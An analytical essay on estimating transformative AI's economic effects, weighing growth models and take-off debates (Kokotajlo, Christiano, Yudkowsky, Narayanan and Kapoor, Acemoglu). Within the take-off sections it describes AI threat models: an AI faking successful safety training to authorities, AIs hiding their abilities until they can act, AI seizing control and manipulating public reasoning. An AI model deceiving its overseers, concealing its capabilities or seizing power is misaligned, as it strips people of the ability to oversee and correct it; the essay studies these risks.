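# Estimating the economic impact of transformative AI when a take-off could cut deployment short

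## What a conservative estimate would have to assume

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Economists, AI companies and public agencies have published many estimates of what advanced AI would do to output, wages and employment. Most cover several years, often ten, and assume that throughout that period firms can buy AI systems and learn to use them, markets and courts keep working, and people stay in control of the technology. Some researchers think a rapid rise in AI capability could end such a period early, and others expect growth so fast that the economy never settles. This makes it hard to say what a conservative estimate would be.

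Published figures for future growth differ widely. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes economic projections for the US Congress, projects in *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) that real US output will grow by an average of 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) cite Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that AI could push growth to something like 10 to 15 percent a year. After ten years, an economy growing at 1.8 percent a year would be about a fifth larger, while one growing at 12 percent would be about three times its original size.

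CBO's low figure already accounts for AI. CBO (2026) expects productivity to grow faster as more firms adopt generative AI, and AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office’s Updated Projections* puts the boost in the forecast at 0.1 percentage point. CBO sees roughly a two-thirds chance that growth before adjusting for inflation will average between 2.7 and 5.1 percent a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. With inflation near 2 percent, the top of that range is real growth of about 3 percent a year, far below 10 percent.

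### Transformative AI and take-off

The comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions comes from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky defines transformative AI by its consequences, while the related term artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to what a system can do, usually any intellectual task that a person can do. Writers have used "transformative" loosely. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019) found some using it for changes on the scale of electricity and others using it, as Karnofsky does, for something much more drastic.

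*The Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, lists among other thresholds output growth of at least 30 percent a year, about ten times the average of the industrial age. Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* reports that the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra used a similar tenfold speed-up of world growth, but required only that the software be able to cause it if people used it everywhere that doing so would be profitable. Software could therefore meet her definition while the economy grows at 2 percent, because nobody has yet put it to work or because something stops them from doing so.

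Take-off is the period in which AI goes from limited usefulness to far exceeding human ability. It may last months or decades, and writers define its start and end differently. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* starts it at human-level AI. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, starts it earlier, when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends it at 100 percent. By "readily" he means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes to their work, and could make them within a year if they treated this as a priority. In his simulations the median take-off lasted 2.9 years, with a tenth of the runs taking less than 0.8 years and a tenth more than 12.5. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, measures take-off by economic output instead. According to Kokotajlo, he calls it slow if the world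 economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, so even a slow take-off needs growth of 19 percent a year.

Davidson's milestones concern what AI could do. He distinguishes this capabilities take-off from an impact take-off, the rise in AI's actual effect on the economy. Growth is easy to measure, he notes, but capabilities might explode while bottlenecks hold GDP back for years. New technologies have typically taken decades to show up in growth figures. Workers and firms that stand to lose will resist, and many people will be slow to hand decisions to machines. His rough guess was that the share of tasks AI could do would take three years to rise from 20 to 100 percent, while the share it actually did would take about ten years to rise from 20 to more than 95 percent. Moll and Imas hold a stronger version of this view. They think the explosion in capabilities has already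 begun, but still regard growth of 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline than double digits for the next 10 to 15 years.

Davidson's ten years apply only if the AI systems do what their developers intend. Otherwise, he expects human caution and slow adoption to limit AI's effects until the systems are able to overpower people. The effects would then arrive all at once, but they would hardly count as economic growth.

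AI capability therefore raises output in the ordinary way only if there is a stable deployment period, in which people sell and use AI under working markets, laws and human control for long enough that its economic effects build up. Slower adoption means this period must last longer. A forecaster who lowers a growth figure because firms adopt new tools slowly is also assuming a longer period in which nothing goes badly wrong. For much of that time, the AI in existence would be far more capable than the AI in use.

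### Growth rates and levels

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what an economy produces in a year, and real GDP is the same quantity with price changes taken out. It grows because people work more, because they have more capital (machines, buildings, software), or because they get more out of both. Total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, captures this last source. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, put labour's share of US income at 60 percent, and with that share the standard accounting is roughly:

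growth of output = growth of TFP + 0.6 × growth of labour + 0.4 × growth of capital

An extra percentage point of TFP growth adds a point to output growth at once, and somewhat more later if the higher returns attract investment. Without TFP growth, adding capital alone runs into diminishing returns because there are fewer workers per machine. Automation weakens that limit. If machines do the work that people did, the weight on capital in production rises towards 1, and firms can add capital far faster than a population can grow. Moll and Imas show that a textbook growth model with unremarkable-looking parameter values can produce a growth explosion in this way.

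They also advise readers to think about levels before growth rates, because it is easier to say how much richer people will be in 15 years than to judge whether 5 or 15 percent is a plausible growth rate. The rate can then be calculated from the level. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows at 4.7 percent a year. One that grows tenfold in that time grows at 16.6 percent a year, and if that rate continues for another 15 years, the economy reaches a hundred times its original size.

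| Growth per year | Size after 10 years | After 15 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 4.7% | 1.6 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 2.6 times | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 4.6 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 14 times | 51 times | 2,600 times |

A cumulative gain over ten years is easy to confuse with an annual growth rate. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu's projection of a 0.71 percent productivity gain over ten years with Anton Korinek's scenario of 18 percent growth a year, and calls the difference 25-fold. But 0.71 percent over a decade is about 0.07 percent a year, and Korinek's scenario is about 16 percentage points above the usual trend. In annual terms, the two differ by a factor of more than 200.

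The estimate also depends on when the growth comes. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five of the 15 years, doubling by the end requires 6.1 percent in each of the other ten, and a tenfold rise requires almost 25 percent. If growth is instead steady but something stops it after year five, about a quarter of the expected gain has arrived on the path to doubling, and about an eighth on the path to a tenfold rise. Faster forecast growth puts more of the total gain in the final years, so the forecast depends more on reaching them.

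GDP also misses some gains in welfare. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, point to free digital goods and better quality in personalised services, which the statistics record poorly or not at all. A low GDP figure can therefore coincide with a large gain in welfare. Because GDP does not measure risk, a low figure can also coincide with great danger.

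### Three meanings of "conservative"

A conservative estimate of growth is usually a low one. *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, a 2025 Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas article by Wynne and Derr, drew four paths for US output per head to 2050. One continues the historical trend of about 1.9 percent growth a year, and another adds 0.3 percentage points to that rate for a decade. In the third, machines end scarcity, and in the fourth, they cause human extinction. Wynne and Derr preferred the 0.3-point path, which uses the low end of a Goldman Sachs range of 0.3 to 3 points. They saw little empirical evidence for giving the two extreme paths much weight. The trend is real evidence, since it held through two world wars, the Great Depression, electrification and the computer. It is weaker evidence about a technology that could take over research itself, because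 the record contains no such technology.

In a stricter sense, a conservative estimate is a floor, a figure that actual growth will equal or exceed whatever happens. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists human extinction alongside growth of 30 percent a year and gains close to nothing, and cites the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects growth of about 5 percent a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. Once the scenarios include extinction, the floor is zero output, which is no use as an estimate. Economists normally use "lower bound" more narrowly. Korinek and Jones's group, for instance, describe their estimate of AI's effect on innovation as probably a lower bound, because their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. The model also leaves out catastrophic risks, which would lower the estimate.

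To people who regulate hazards, a conservative estimate is one that assumes the danger is large. In *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), Nichols and Zeckhauser described how US agencies estimated cancer risks by choosing the more alarming assumption at each step and aiming for a plausible upper bound. They objected that the caution multiplies. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and the assessor doubles each, the answer is 32 times too high. Multiplying cautious assumptions can also make an estimate too low. Many estimates of AI's effect on growth multiply the share of tasks that AI can do by the share of firms that use it, the saving per task and other factors. Setting four such factors at half their expected values gives a sixteenth of the expected effect, even though each choice looks moderate.

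Even within one field, "conservative" can have opposite meanings. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) estimates the cost of scenarios in which people lose control of AI. For a scenario with decades of economic dislocation, it uses the fall in world output during the first three years of the Great Depression and calls the result "extremely conservative", meaning that the figure probably counts too little harm. A safety regulator would call the same figure reckless for that reason.

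Different meanings of "conservative" can produce very different estimates. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 60 percent chance that the economy grows at 2 percent a year for ten years, a 30 percent chance that it grows at 15 percent, and a 10 percent chance that a catastrophe reduces output to nothing. The most likely result is an economy 22 percent larger, and the worst is no output at all. The average is an economy almost twice its present size. On these odds, the 22 percent figure is a poor central estimate, and it is not cautious either, because it leaves out a one-in-ten chance of disaster. The average is also a poor warning, because gains in output have no limit while losses stop at 100 percent, and because it does not count the lives lost.

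Which growth assumption is cautious also depends on who is deciding. AI Frontiers points out that a treasury that borrows against an AI boom that never comes risks a debt crisis, while one that plans for modest growth and gets explosive growth may face mass unemployment with a safety net that wasn't designed for it. Assuming low growth is therefore cautious for a pension budget but risky for unemployment insurance or rules on dangerous models. Nichols and Zeckhauser would separate risk assessment from decision-making, so that assessors report the range and the most likely value, and decision-makers openly add whatever margin of safety they want. That advice suits AI well, though following it requires probabilities that nobody can yet estimate from past cases.

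### Conditional and unconditional estimates

A factory owner who expects to earn 10 million dollars a year may forecast revenue of 100 million over ten years. This is a conditional estimate, which holds only if a stated assumption is true, in this case that the factory stays standing. An unconditional estimate weights each possibility by its probability. If there is a one-in-five chance that a fire closes the factory for good after year five, the expected revenue is 0.8 × 100 plus 0.2 × 50, or 90 million dollars. The forecast of 100 million is sound as long as readers don't take it for an unconditional estimate.

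Most figures for AI and growth are conditional in this way, and careful researchers state the conditions. CBO projects what would happen if tax and spending laws generally stayed as they are. Korinek and his co-authors run scenarios from less than half a point of extra growth to growth of 15 percent a year by 2030, attach no probabilities to them, and list catastrophic risks and politics among what they leave out. The economists in Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's conference volume were instructed to assume that transformative AI exists and reason from there. Moll and Imas spell out such conditions more fully than most, listing the absence of AI-driven cyber incidents that destroy economic value among the assumptions behind forecasts of explosive growth.

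A factory owner who estimates future revenue while allowing for the risk of fire has two advantages over an AI forecaster. Insurers have seen enough fires to price the risk, and the chance of fire has little to do with how well the product sells, so the owner can estimate revenue and risk separately and then combine them. With AI, the capability that would produce very fast growth may also end the stable period. If rapid progress usually brings an interruption and slow progress usually does not, then AI improves slowly in most futures with ten undisturbed years. An estimate that assumes ten such years would be low for that reason alone, and it would be a poor guide to the growth to expect from powerful AI.

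A few economists have included the danger in their models. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites Jones (2024), who examines the trade-off between growth and existential risk, and Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), who show that gradual adoption can be best for society when the harms are uncertain. If an estimate leaves the danger out, the size of its error depends heavily on when the interruption comes. An interruption in year nine would leave much of a ten-year forecast intact, but one before firms had widely adopted the technology would eliminate almost all of the forecast gain.

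## Arguments that a take-off could come before large economic effects

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the take-off scenario *AI 2027*, thinks it reasonably likely that an interruption would come before firms had put AI to much use. His reasons concern the order in which advanced AI's effects would appear, and don't depend on when it arrives.

### Two effects with separate delays

Kokotajlo cares most about the point of no return, the time after which people can do little to change how AI development turns out. He expects people to lose influence gradually, perhaps years before any visible disaster. The point might come when a company deploys a dangerous system, or earlier, when it finishes training one.

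He then compares this with faster economic growth. Apart from AI, he can think of nothing that is likely to speed up world growth within about twenty years, and he has considered fusion power, space mining and 3D printing. Growth will therefore speed up some time after AI acquires certain abilities, once firms have built products around them and customers have bought those products. A point of no return would also follow certain AI abilities after a delay. But the abilities may be different ones, and the delay may be shorter. The point of no return comes first whenever

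arrival of dangerous abilities + delay before people lose control < arrival of productive abilities + delay before growth rises

Suppose that AI able to transform the economy arrives in 2030 and takes six years to spread, while AI able to seize control arrives in 2033 and takes one year to do so. The point of no return would then come in 2034, two years before growth picks up, even though the economically useful AI arrived first.

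With other numbers the order reverses, and Kokotajlo accepts this. He thinks growth could speed up at the same time as the point of no return, or years before it. He argues that anyone who expects the two to coincide must show that both the abilities and the delays are closely linked. That is fair, but it gives no probability for either order. Great uncertainty about the two dates makes it likely that they are far apart, but doesn't settle which comes first.

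One objection is that AI can be useful in far more ways than it can be catastrophic, so some extra growth should come first. Kokotajlo replies that growth speeds up only when AI automates an unusually large share of human tasks, say 30 percent, and that those tasks might well include enough to cause a point of no return. The size of the world economy supports his argument, because with output of roughly 100 trillion dollars a year, AI would have to add a trillion dollars in a single year to raise growth by one percentage point. AI companies can become very large before that happens, and Kokotajlo agrees that their market value is a better warning sign than GDP.

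### Kokotajlo's scenarios

Kokotajlo lists nine kinds of scenario in which a take-off could come before large economic effects, including a catch-all for those he hasn't thought of. In the most familiar kind, AI improves very suddenly. If the skills that matter strategically are closely related, AI could go from doing nothing important to doing everything, at first badly and expensively but soon well and cheaply, which would leave almost no time for products to spread. If the skills are unrelated, he argues, the dangerous ones might come before the profitable ones. But they might also reliably come later, since companies that sell AI have a stronger commercial reason to teach it skills such as bookkeeping than dangerous ones.

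A political or military takeover could be quicker than an economic transformation because it needs less AI. To speed up the whole world economy, AI has to do many jobs more cheaply than people, and firms have to design, test and mass-produce new products, often against established competitors. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive for that, but a political faction might think it worth the price. An AI whose safety training had failed might not need to seize power openly. It would only have to convince the authorities that the training had worked, which some respected people would probably already believe. People could bring about the same result using AI that has no goals of its own. For instance, a company that dismissed the risks could use its models to persuade others to dismiss them too.

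Kokotajlo described the opposition to such an AI as a tiny group of researchers who wrote blog posts. But Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) complained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that belief in coming superintelligence dominated the discussion of AI, so such an AI would now have many more people to persuade.

The economy could keep growing after people lose control of AI. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a government and a technology company pool their computers and build an AI of roughly human ability that costs 10,000 dollars per hour of thought. It is clever enough to neutralise its opponents but too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so world output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. Even an exactly correct forecast of that output would not show that people had lost control, and that the stable deployment period had ended, before the growth began.

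Economic growth can also stay low because nobody sells the best AI. Kokotajlo imagines a cold war between superpowers in which most of the best AI research is not for sale, and AI companies have already withheld some models for other reasons. The delay before growth rises could then last indefinitely, because it depends on when someone decides to sell the AI rather than on how fast customers learn to use it. Anyone who judged AI's abilities by growth figures during that delay would badly underestimate them.

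AI persuasion tools might damage public reasoning so much that people could no longer agree on how to govern AI. This could happen without any collapse and while the economy kept growing, so the scenario is hard to date or test. The early evidence is mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2025 that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened, but that the harm flattering chatbots did to some users had surprised most observers.

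People might also cause a catastrophe with AI tools, by accident or on purpose. Kokotajlo says that dozens of actors can already cause an existential catastrophe, one that would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, while none can speed up world growth. "Dozens" looks too high, because only nine states have nuclear weapons and experts disagree about whether even a full nuclear war would end humanity. But the comparison still supports the argument somewhat, since destruction generally takes less cooperation than making the whole world richer. However, the nuclear states have gone eight decades without a nuclear war, which suggests that actors able to cause a catastrophe may not do so for a long time.

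Finally, research tools might improve faster than products can spread, because each generation of tools would help researchers build the next. By the time the first generation had raised world growth above its usual 3 percent or so, laboratories would have several better ones, and one of those might be dangerous almost at once. Davidson's *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* supports part of this. Assuming that AI matches people across the board by 2100, Davidson gives a 50 percent chance that take-off lasts less than three years when measured by cognitive tasks across the economy, but only about 30 percent when measured by the tasks involved in AI research. The economy-wide take-off looks faster because the one in AI research starts earlier. When AI can do a fifth of ordinary cognitive work, he expects it to be able to do more than a fifth of the work of improving AI.

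Kokotajlo points out that a long list makes it more likely that at least one of these things happens. But they are far from independent, because most of them depend on the same assumption, that very capable AI appears while ordinary adoption is still slow.

### European conquest and industrial growth

Kokotajlo uses European conquest as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, and he thinks other peoples could by then do little to reverse this. The Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and world growth took off only around 1850. Conquest could also be quick, as when Hernán Cortés took Mexico in two years. On this reading, a moderate technological lead put Europeans on course to dominate the world well before technology made the world much richer.

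When Kokotajlo posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter disputed the chronology with population figures. Population is a fair guide to output before industrialization because most people lived close to subsistence. The population of the United Kingdom grew by 0.14 percent a year from 1000 to 1500, by 0.39 percent from 1500 to 1700, and by 0.76 percent from 1700 to 1820. Even the first of these rates was fast by ancient standards. If the world's population had grown at 0.14 percent a year from 5000 BC to 1000 AD, it would have increased about 4,000-fold, but the usual estimates are closer to 50-fold. Growth was therefore already speeding up during the conquests.

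Kokotajlo answered with estimates of world output, which grew by 0.27 percent a year in the sixteenth century, 0.12 percent from 1600 to 1650 and 0.40 percent from 1650 to 1700. He argued that an observer could not have recognised a new pattern until about 1700, when the outcome was already settled. But he conceded that the case supported a wide gap between the point of no return and faster growth less strongly than he had thought. The commenter also offered a modern equivalent, in which US output doubles in 15 years and then again in seven, and a cautious observer recognises the change only at the end. A quadrupling of output in 22 years is a very large economic effect, so in this version of the history the growth and the loss of control largely overlap.

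Kokotajlo warns against relying on the analogy, because other historical cases might fit better and he isn't sure what in this one corresponds to an AI that escapes human control. The cases also differ in a way that matters for economic estimates, because the conquerors were people who went on farming and trading. Conquest therefore changed who controlled the world's output more than it threatened to end it.

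### The dispute over output doublings

Paul Christiano expects more economic warning from a slow take-off, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), so Christiano is predicting an intermediate stage of several years with growth far faster than any in modern experience.

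He reasons that people can usually build a slightly worse version of something first, and that the worse version is usually almost as useful. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, another company could probably have raised half as much six months earlier, trained an AI that would merely transform the world, and made enormous profits in the meantime. Similarly, AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before AI that is very good at it.

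History mostly fits his criterion. The research group AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found such times only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. The Industrial Revolution was slow by this test. The two exceptions may be errors in the data, because estimates for prehistory are very uncertain, but they fall in the period when farming spread, which is one of the two precedents for transformative AI.

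In a 2021 written debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky based much of his case for ordinary growth until a sudden end on regulation and bureaucracy. He argued that countries could already raise output a great deal by allowing more housing and immigration, but choose not to. If the law stops people from building houses, it will stop AI from building them too. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the remaining delay is bureaucratic, so an AI that designs one in an hour would change little. Such obstacles could hold back useful AI for years, but they would not restrain an AI that ignored the law.

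Yudkowsky also argues that smooth technical progress can have abrupt effects. A nuclear chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones, but keeps growing at 1.001. Likewise, an AI would have reason to lie low while it could hide only 95 percent of what it was doing, and to act once it could hide everything. Alexander explains that if AIs concealed their abilities in this way, growth would look slower than expected just before the end.

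Yudkowsky and Christiano argued longest about chimpanzees, which share most of the human brain's design but have had almost none of humanity's impact. Christiano replied that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so it had left easy improvements unused. AI companies do select for usefulness, he argued, and would adopt such improvements as soon as they found them. Yudkowsky still held that humans prove a fairly small change in design can produce very general intelligence, and that somebody might find such a change in AI before shallower systems had spread through the economy.

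Alexander thinks neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano should put much weight on the analogy. On self-improvement he finds Christiano more convincing, because Yudkowsky has to assume a wide gap in which better AI helps AI researchers little more than before, followed by an enormous jump. Alexander sees no particular evidence for such a gap. Yudkowsky's examples, from Bitcoin to the first aeroplane, show that jumps happen, but he chose them because they were jumps.

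Christiano considers a sudden take-off unlikely, but his theory assumes that people use AI as it improves. He told Yudkowsky that a sudden take-off would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day became willing. Keeping AI out of use through secrecy or regulation could therefore lead to a sudden take-off.

Both theories predict ordinary growth until late in the process, so another year of 2 or 3 percent growth is poor evidence that the stable period will last. Christiano thinks a better indicator is how much revenue AI earns before it becomes transformative.

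### AI output that triples every year

A simple model shows how small the difference between a slow and a fast take-off can be. In a comment on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, Christiano treated AI as a perfect substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose people produce 81 units every year, while AI output starts at 1 unit and triples annually.

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth since previous year |
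|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 1 | 82 | – |
| 1 | 81 | 3 | 84 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 81 | 9 | 90 | 7.1% |
| 3 | 81 | 27 | 108 | 20% |
| 4 | 81 | 81 | 162 | 50% |
| 5 | 81 | 243 | 324 | 100% |

Total output grows by a factor of 1.98 in the first four years and then doubles in the fifth, so this take-off just fails to count as slow. If human output also grew by 0.7 percent a year, total output would double in the first four years and the take-off would count as slow.

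The result depends heavily on how fast AI output grows. If AI output quadruples every year, total output rises by only 50 percent in the four years before total output first doubles in a single year. If AI output grows 2.5-fold every year, total output almost triples over the same four-year period. Christiano wrote that he had once put the chance of a fast take-off, by his own definition, at 30 percent and had since raised it to 40 or 50 percent. Almost all of that probability was for cases that only just met his definition, and he put the chance of a much more abrupt jump at less than 10 percent.

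For estimating economic effects, the point in the table at which growth is interrupted matters more than the label. Output is only 10 percent above its starting level after two years of tripling, but almost four times that level after five. An interruption at the end of year two would therefore leave a gain that looks like a few years of strong ordinary growth, even though AI had been improving at the same pace all along.

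Real work rarely divides so neatly between people and machines. Two kinds of work are complementary when each makes the other more productive, as when AI drafts contracts and lawyers check them. People and AI then produce more together than they would separately. This makes growth come earlier, because the first AI systems have many people to help, but slows it later, when AI is plentiful and human labor is scarce.

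Suppose, for illustration, that humans and AI working together produce a bonus equal to twice the square root of the product of their separate outputs. If AI output again triples every year, total output rises from 100 to 324 in four years and grows by 87 percent in the fifth. Output has more than tripled before its first one-year doubling, so the take-off is clearly slow.

Christiano thinks complementarity is widespread. He sees perhaps a 30 percent chance that one form of it, which comes from differences in how long a task AI can handle, would be enough by itself to make the take-off clearly slow. The need for computers would also slow it, because AI research requires them as well as ideas, and their supply grows less easily than the supply of AI workers. Diminishing returns would slow it further, since doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the number of discoveries.

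A take-off could come before large economic effects because few people work on AI research. AI systems equivalent to a few million workers could greatly speed up that field while adding little to the output of a world with billions of workers. A commenter who replied to Christiano also thought the complementarity between humans and AI was low enough to ignore, citing Amdahl's law, under which the slowest step limits the speed of a whole process. If a human step wastes most of a machine's speed, firms have a strong reason to remove the human. This argument is weaker where law or custom prevents them from doing so.

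### The case for slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did. Newman's *Lab vs. Life* describes their model as four stages: researchers invent methods, companies turn these into products, people and firms adopt the products, and organisations and laws then change to make good use of them. The early stages depend on experience gained in the later ones. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed about three hours of play against itself to surpass every human at chess, whereas developers of self-driving cars have spent two decades on careful trials. Much valuable work is more like driving than chess in this respect. In a talk for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan said that AI's transformative effects would unfold over decades.

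The essay gives evidence for this. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier helped compile about 50 cases of machine learning being used to make decisions about individuals, such as by predicting who will commit a crime. They found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. In August 2024, 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

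Narayanan and Kapoor argue that both the benefits and the risks of AI arise when people deploy it, and that companies' progress in developing it matters much less. Their argument doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. If they are right, Kokotajlo's argument is much weaker, because danger and growth would both depend on the slow process of deployment, and the point of no return could not come long before the economic effects.

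The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the team behind *AI 2027*, disputes this link. It argues that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, whereas the Princeton essay looks mainly at cautious ones such as hospitals and courts. The adopters who matter most in its scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces. A company that uses its own models for research needs no customers and faces little regulation. This kind of deployment could make AI far more capable, and therefore more dangerous, while barely showing up in GDP.

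The two teams disagree even about how much AI is used today. AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 12 percent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11 percent in 2023. They add that the share of doctors using AI exceeds half only if tasks such as transcribing notes are counted. Because these figures depend so much on what counts as use, they are a weak basis for estimating growth.

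AI Futures Project also argues that learning from the real world need not take decades. Some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, so self-driving cars may have needed long trials only because past AI learned inefficiently. AI that learns more efficiently could shorten the trials, but it would not by itself shorten the time that regulators, insurers and customers take to trust the results.

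*AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply, accepts that early effects may be gradual but argues that this doesn't make AI similar to earlier technologies. The objection is sound, since Christiano and Yudkowsky also expect a gradual start.

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that barriers to adoption will persist however capable AI becomes. They also claim that people can keep advanced AI under control without first working out how to give it the right goals, and that this is not especially hard. They acknowledge that a reader can accept either claim and reject the other, and they report that the economic one has been more popular. A long, stable deployment period requires both claims to be true. Someone who accepts slow adoption but doubts that people can control AI ends up close to Yudkowsky, who also expects slow adoption to keep growth ordinary until the end.

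Newman reads Narayanan and Kapoor's essay as predicting that no quick route leads to AI so general that it breaks the pattern of past technologies, and as assuming that people will choose to keep supervising AI closely even when it is tempting to stop. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself. They also expect that if they are wrong, the whole thesis will fail rather than just part of it. A forecaster who relies on them therefore cannot account for that possibility by lowering the growth rate by a few tenths of a point.

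### A growth explosion without a catastrophe

A take-off could also go well and still end the settled period. Explosive growth usually means growth about ten times faster than today's. In Asterisk's debate *The Great Inflection?*, one participant gave it a 65 percent chance once AI automates the vast majority of the tasks that people do now. The other gave it 10 to 20 percent, mostly near the low end. If growth in output per head jumped from 2 to 20 percent a year, a decade would bring about as much growth as 90 years at the old rate. Forecasts based on today's jobs, wages and rates of adoption would soon be out of date.

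An early take-off is not by itself a reason to lower an estimate of future output. The estimate could be too high or too low, depending on whether people keep control of AI and are free to use it. For example, a forecast of 2 percent annual growth for ten years implies an economy 22 percent larger at the end. If a catastrophe stops all production after year five, output in year ten is zero. If annual growth instead jumps to 20 percent after year five, the economy ends up 2.7 times its original size.

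## Growth models that predict modest effects

Many of the lowest estimates of AI's effect on output come from a short multiplication. Suppose that a task accounts for 5 percent of all costs in an economy and that AI makes it 20 percent cheaper. The economy can then produce as much as before with 1 percent fewer resources, so TFP rises by about 1 percent. Adding up the savings on every task that AI affects gives the task-based formula:

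gain in TFP = share of the economy affected × average cost saving

Economists call this result Hulten's theorem. It is an approximation that works best for small changes, and it assumes markets are competitive enough for prices to reflect costs. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) used a version of it to argue that AI would add far less over ten years than most forecasters expected.

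### One formula with two sets of inputs

The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other numbers into Acemoglu's formula and got a gain ten times as large. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets the inputs side by side:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
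| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of value added, adjusted for exposure | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Acemoglu's estimate of the TFP gain is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535, or about 0.66 percent. (AI Frontiers quotes 0.71 percent, from a slightly different version of the same estimate.) The last factor is labour's share of production costs, included because the savings are only on labour. GDP rises by more than TFP because higher productivity attracts investment, and MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives Acemoglu's GDP estimate as 1.1 to 1.6 percent over the decade.

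No single input explains the tenfold gap between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's. If Acemoglu had used their figure only for exposed tasks, his estimate would have been 2.0 percent. Changing only the figure for profitable tasks would have given 1.4 percent, and changing only the cost saving would have given 1.0 percent. The full gap appears only when all the inputs change together, as Nichols and Zeckhauser described for cancer risks.

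Other forecasters have used similar reasoning. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's two factors but counts a wider range of occupations as affected. Goldman Sachs, whose assumptions appear in Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), assumed that generative AI could substitute for up to a quarter of current work. It expected widespread adoption to add about 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. Acemoglu's figure of 0.07 points is for TFP, but the difference in measure is far too small to explain the gap.

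Two of Acemoglu's inputs hold AI's abilities close to where they stood when his working paper came out in 2024. He took the exposed share from existing estimates of which tasks AI could affect, and the cost saving from productivity gains that researchers had already measured. The 23 percent covers what firms could profitably automate within ten years, but it applies only to the tasks already counted as exposed. MIT Sloan puts the product of the two shares at about 5 percent of all tasks.

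Aghion and Bunel chose larger numbers, but theirs also stay fixed for the decade. If AI becomes able to do a new kind of work in year three, the formula omits the gains until someone raises the exposed share. Acemoglu's figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much AI of roughly the 2024 kind would add once firms had put it to use, but it leaves out the new capabilities that a decade of rapid progress would bring.

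The formula also measures a one-time rise in the level of output. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare such gains to the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only while people were installing it but left output per hour permanently higher. Technologies that set off a stream of further inventions raise growth for longer. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* mainly objects that Acemoglu dismisses this channel in a sentence. It argues that even a moderate change, in which more fields of research come to rely on heavy computing, could double the rate of productivity growth.

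Some of the factors left out would lower the estimate. Acemoglu notes that AI may create new tasks with negative social value, such as designing algorithms for online manipulation. Firms would pay for this work and GDP would include it, though people would be worse off.

### Weak links

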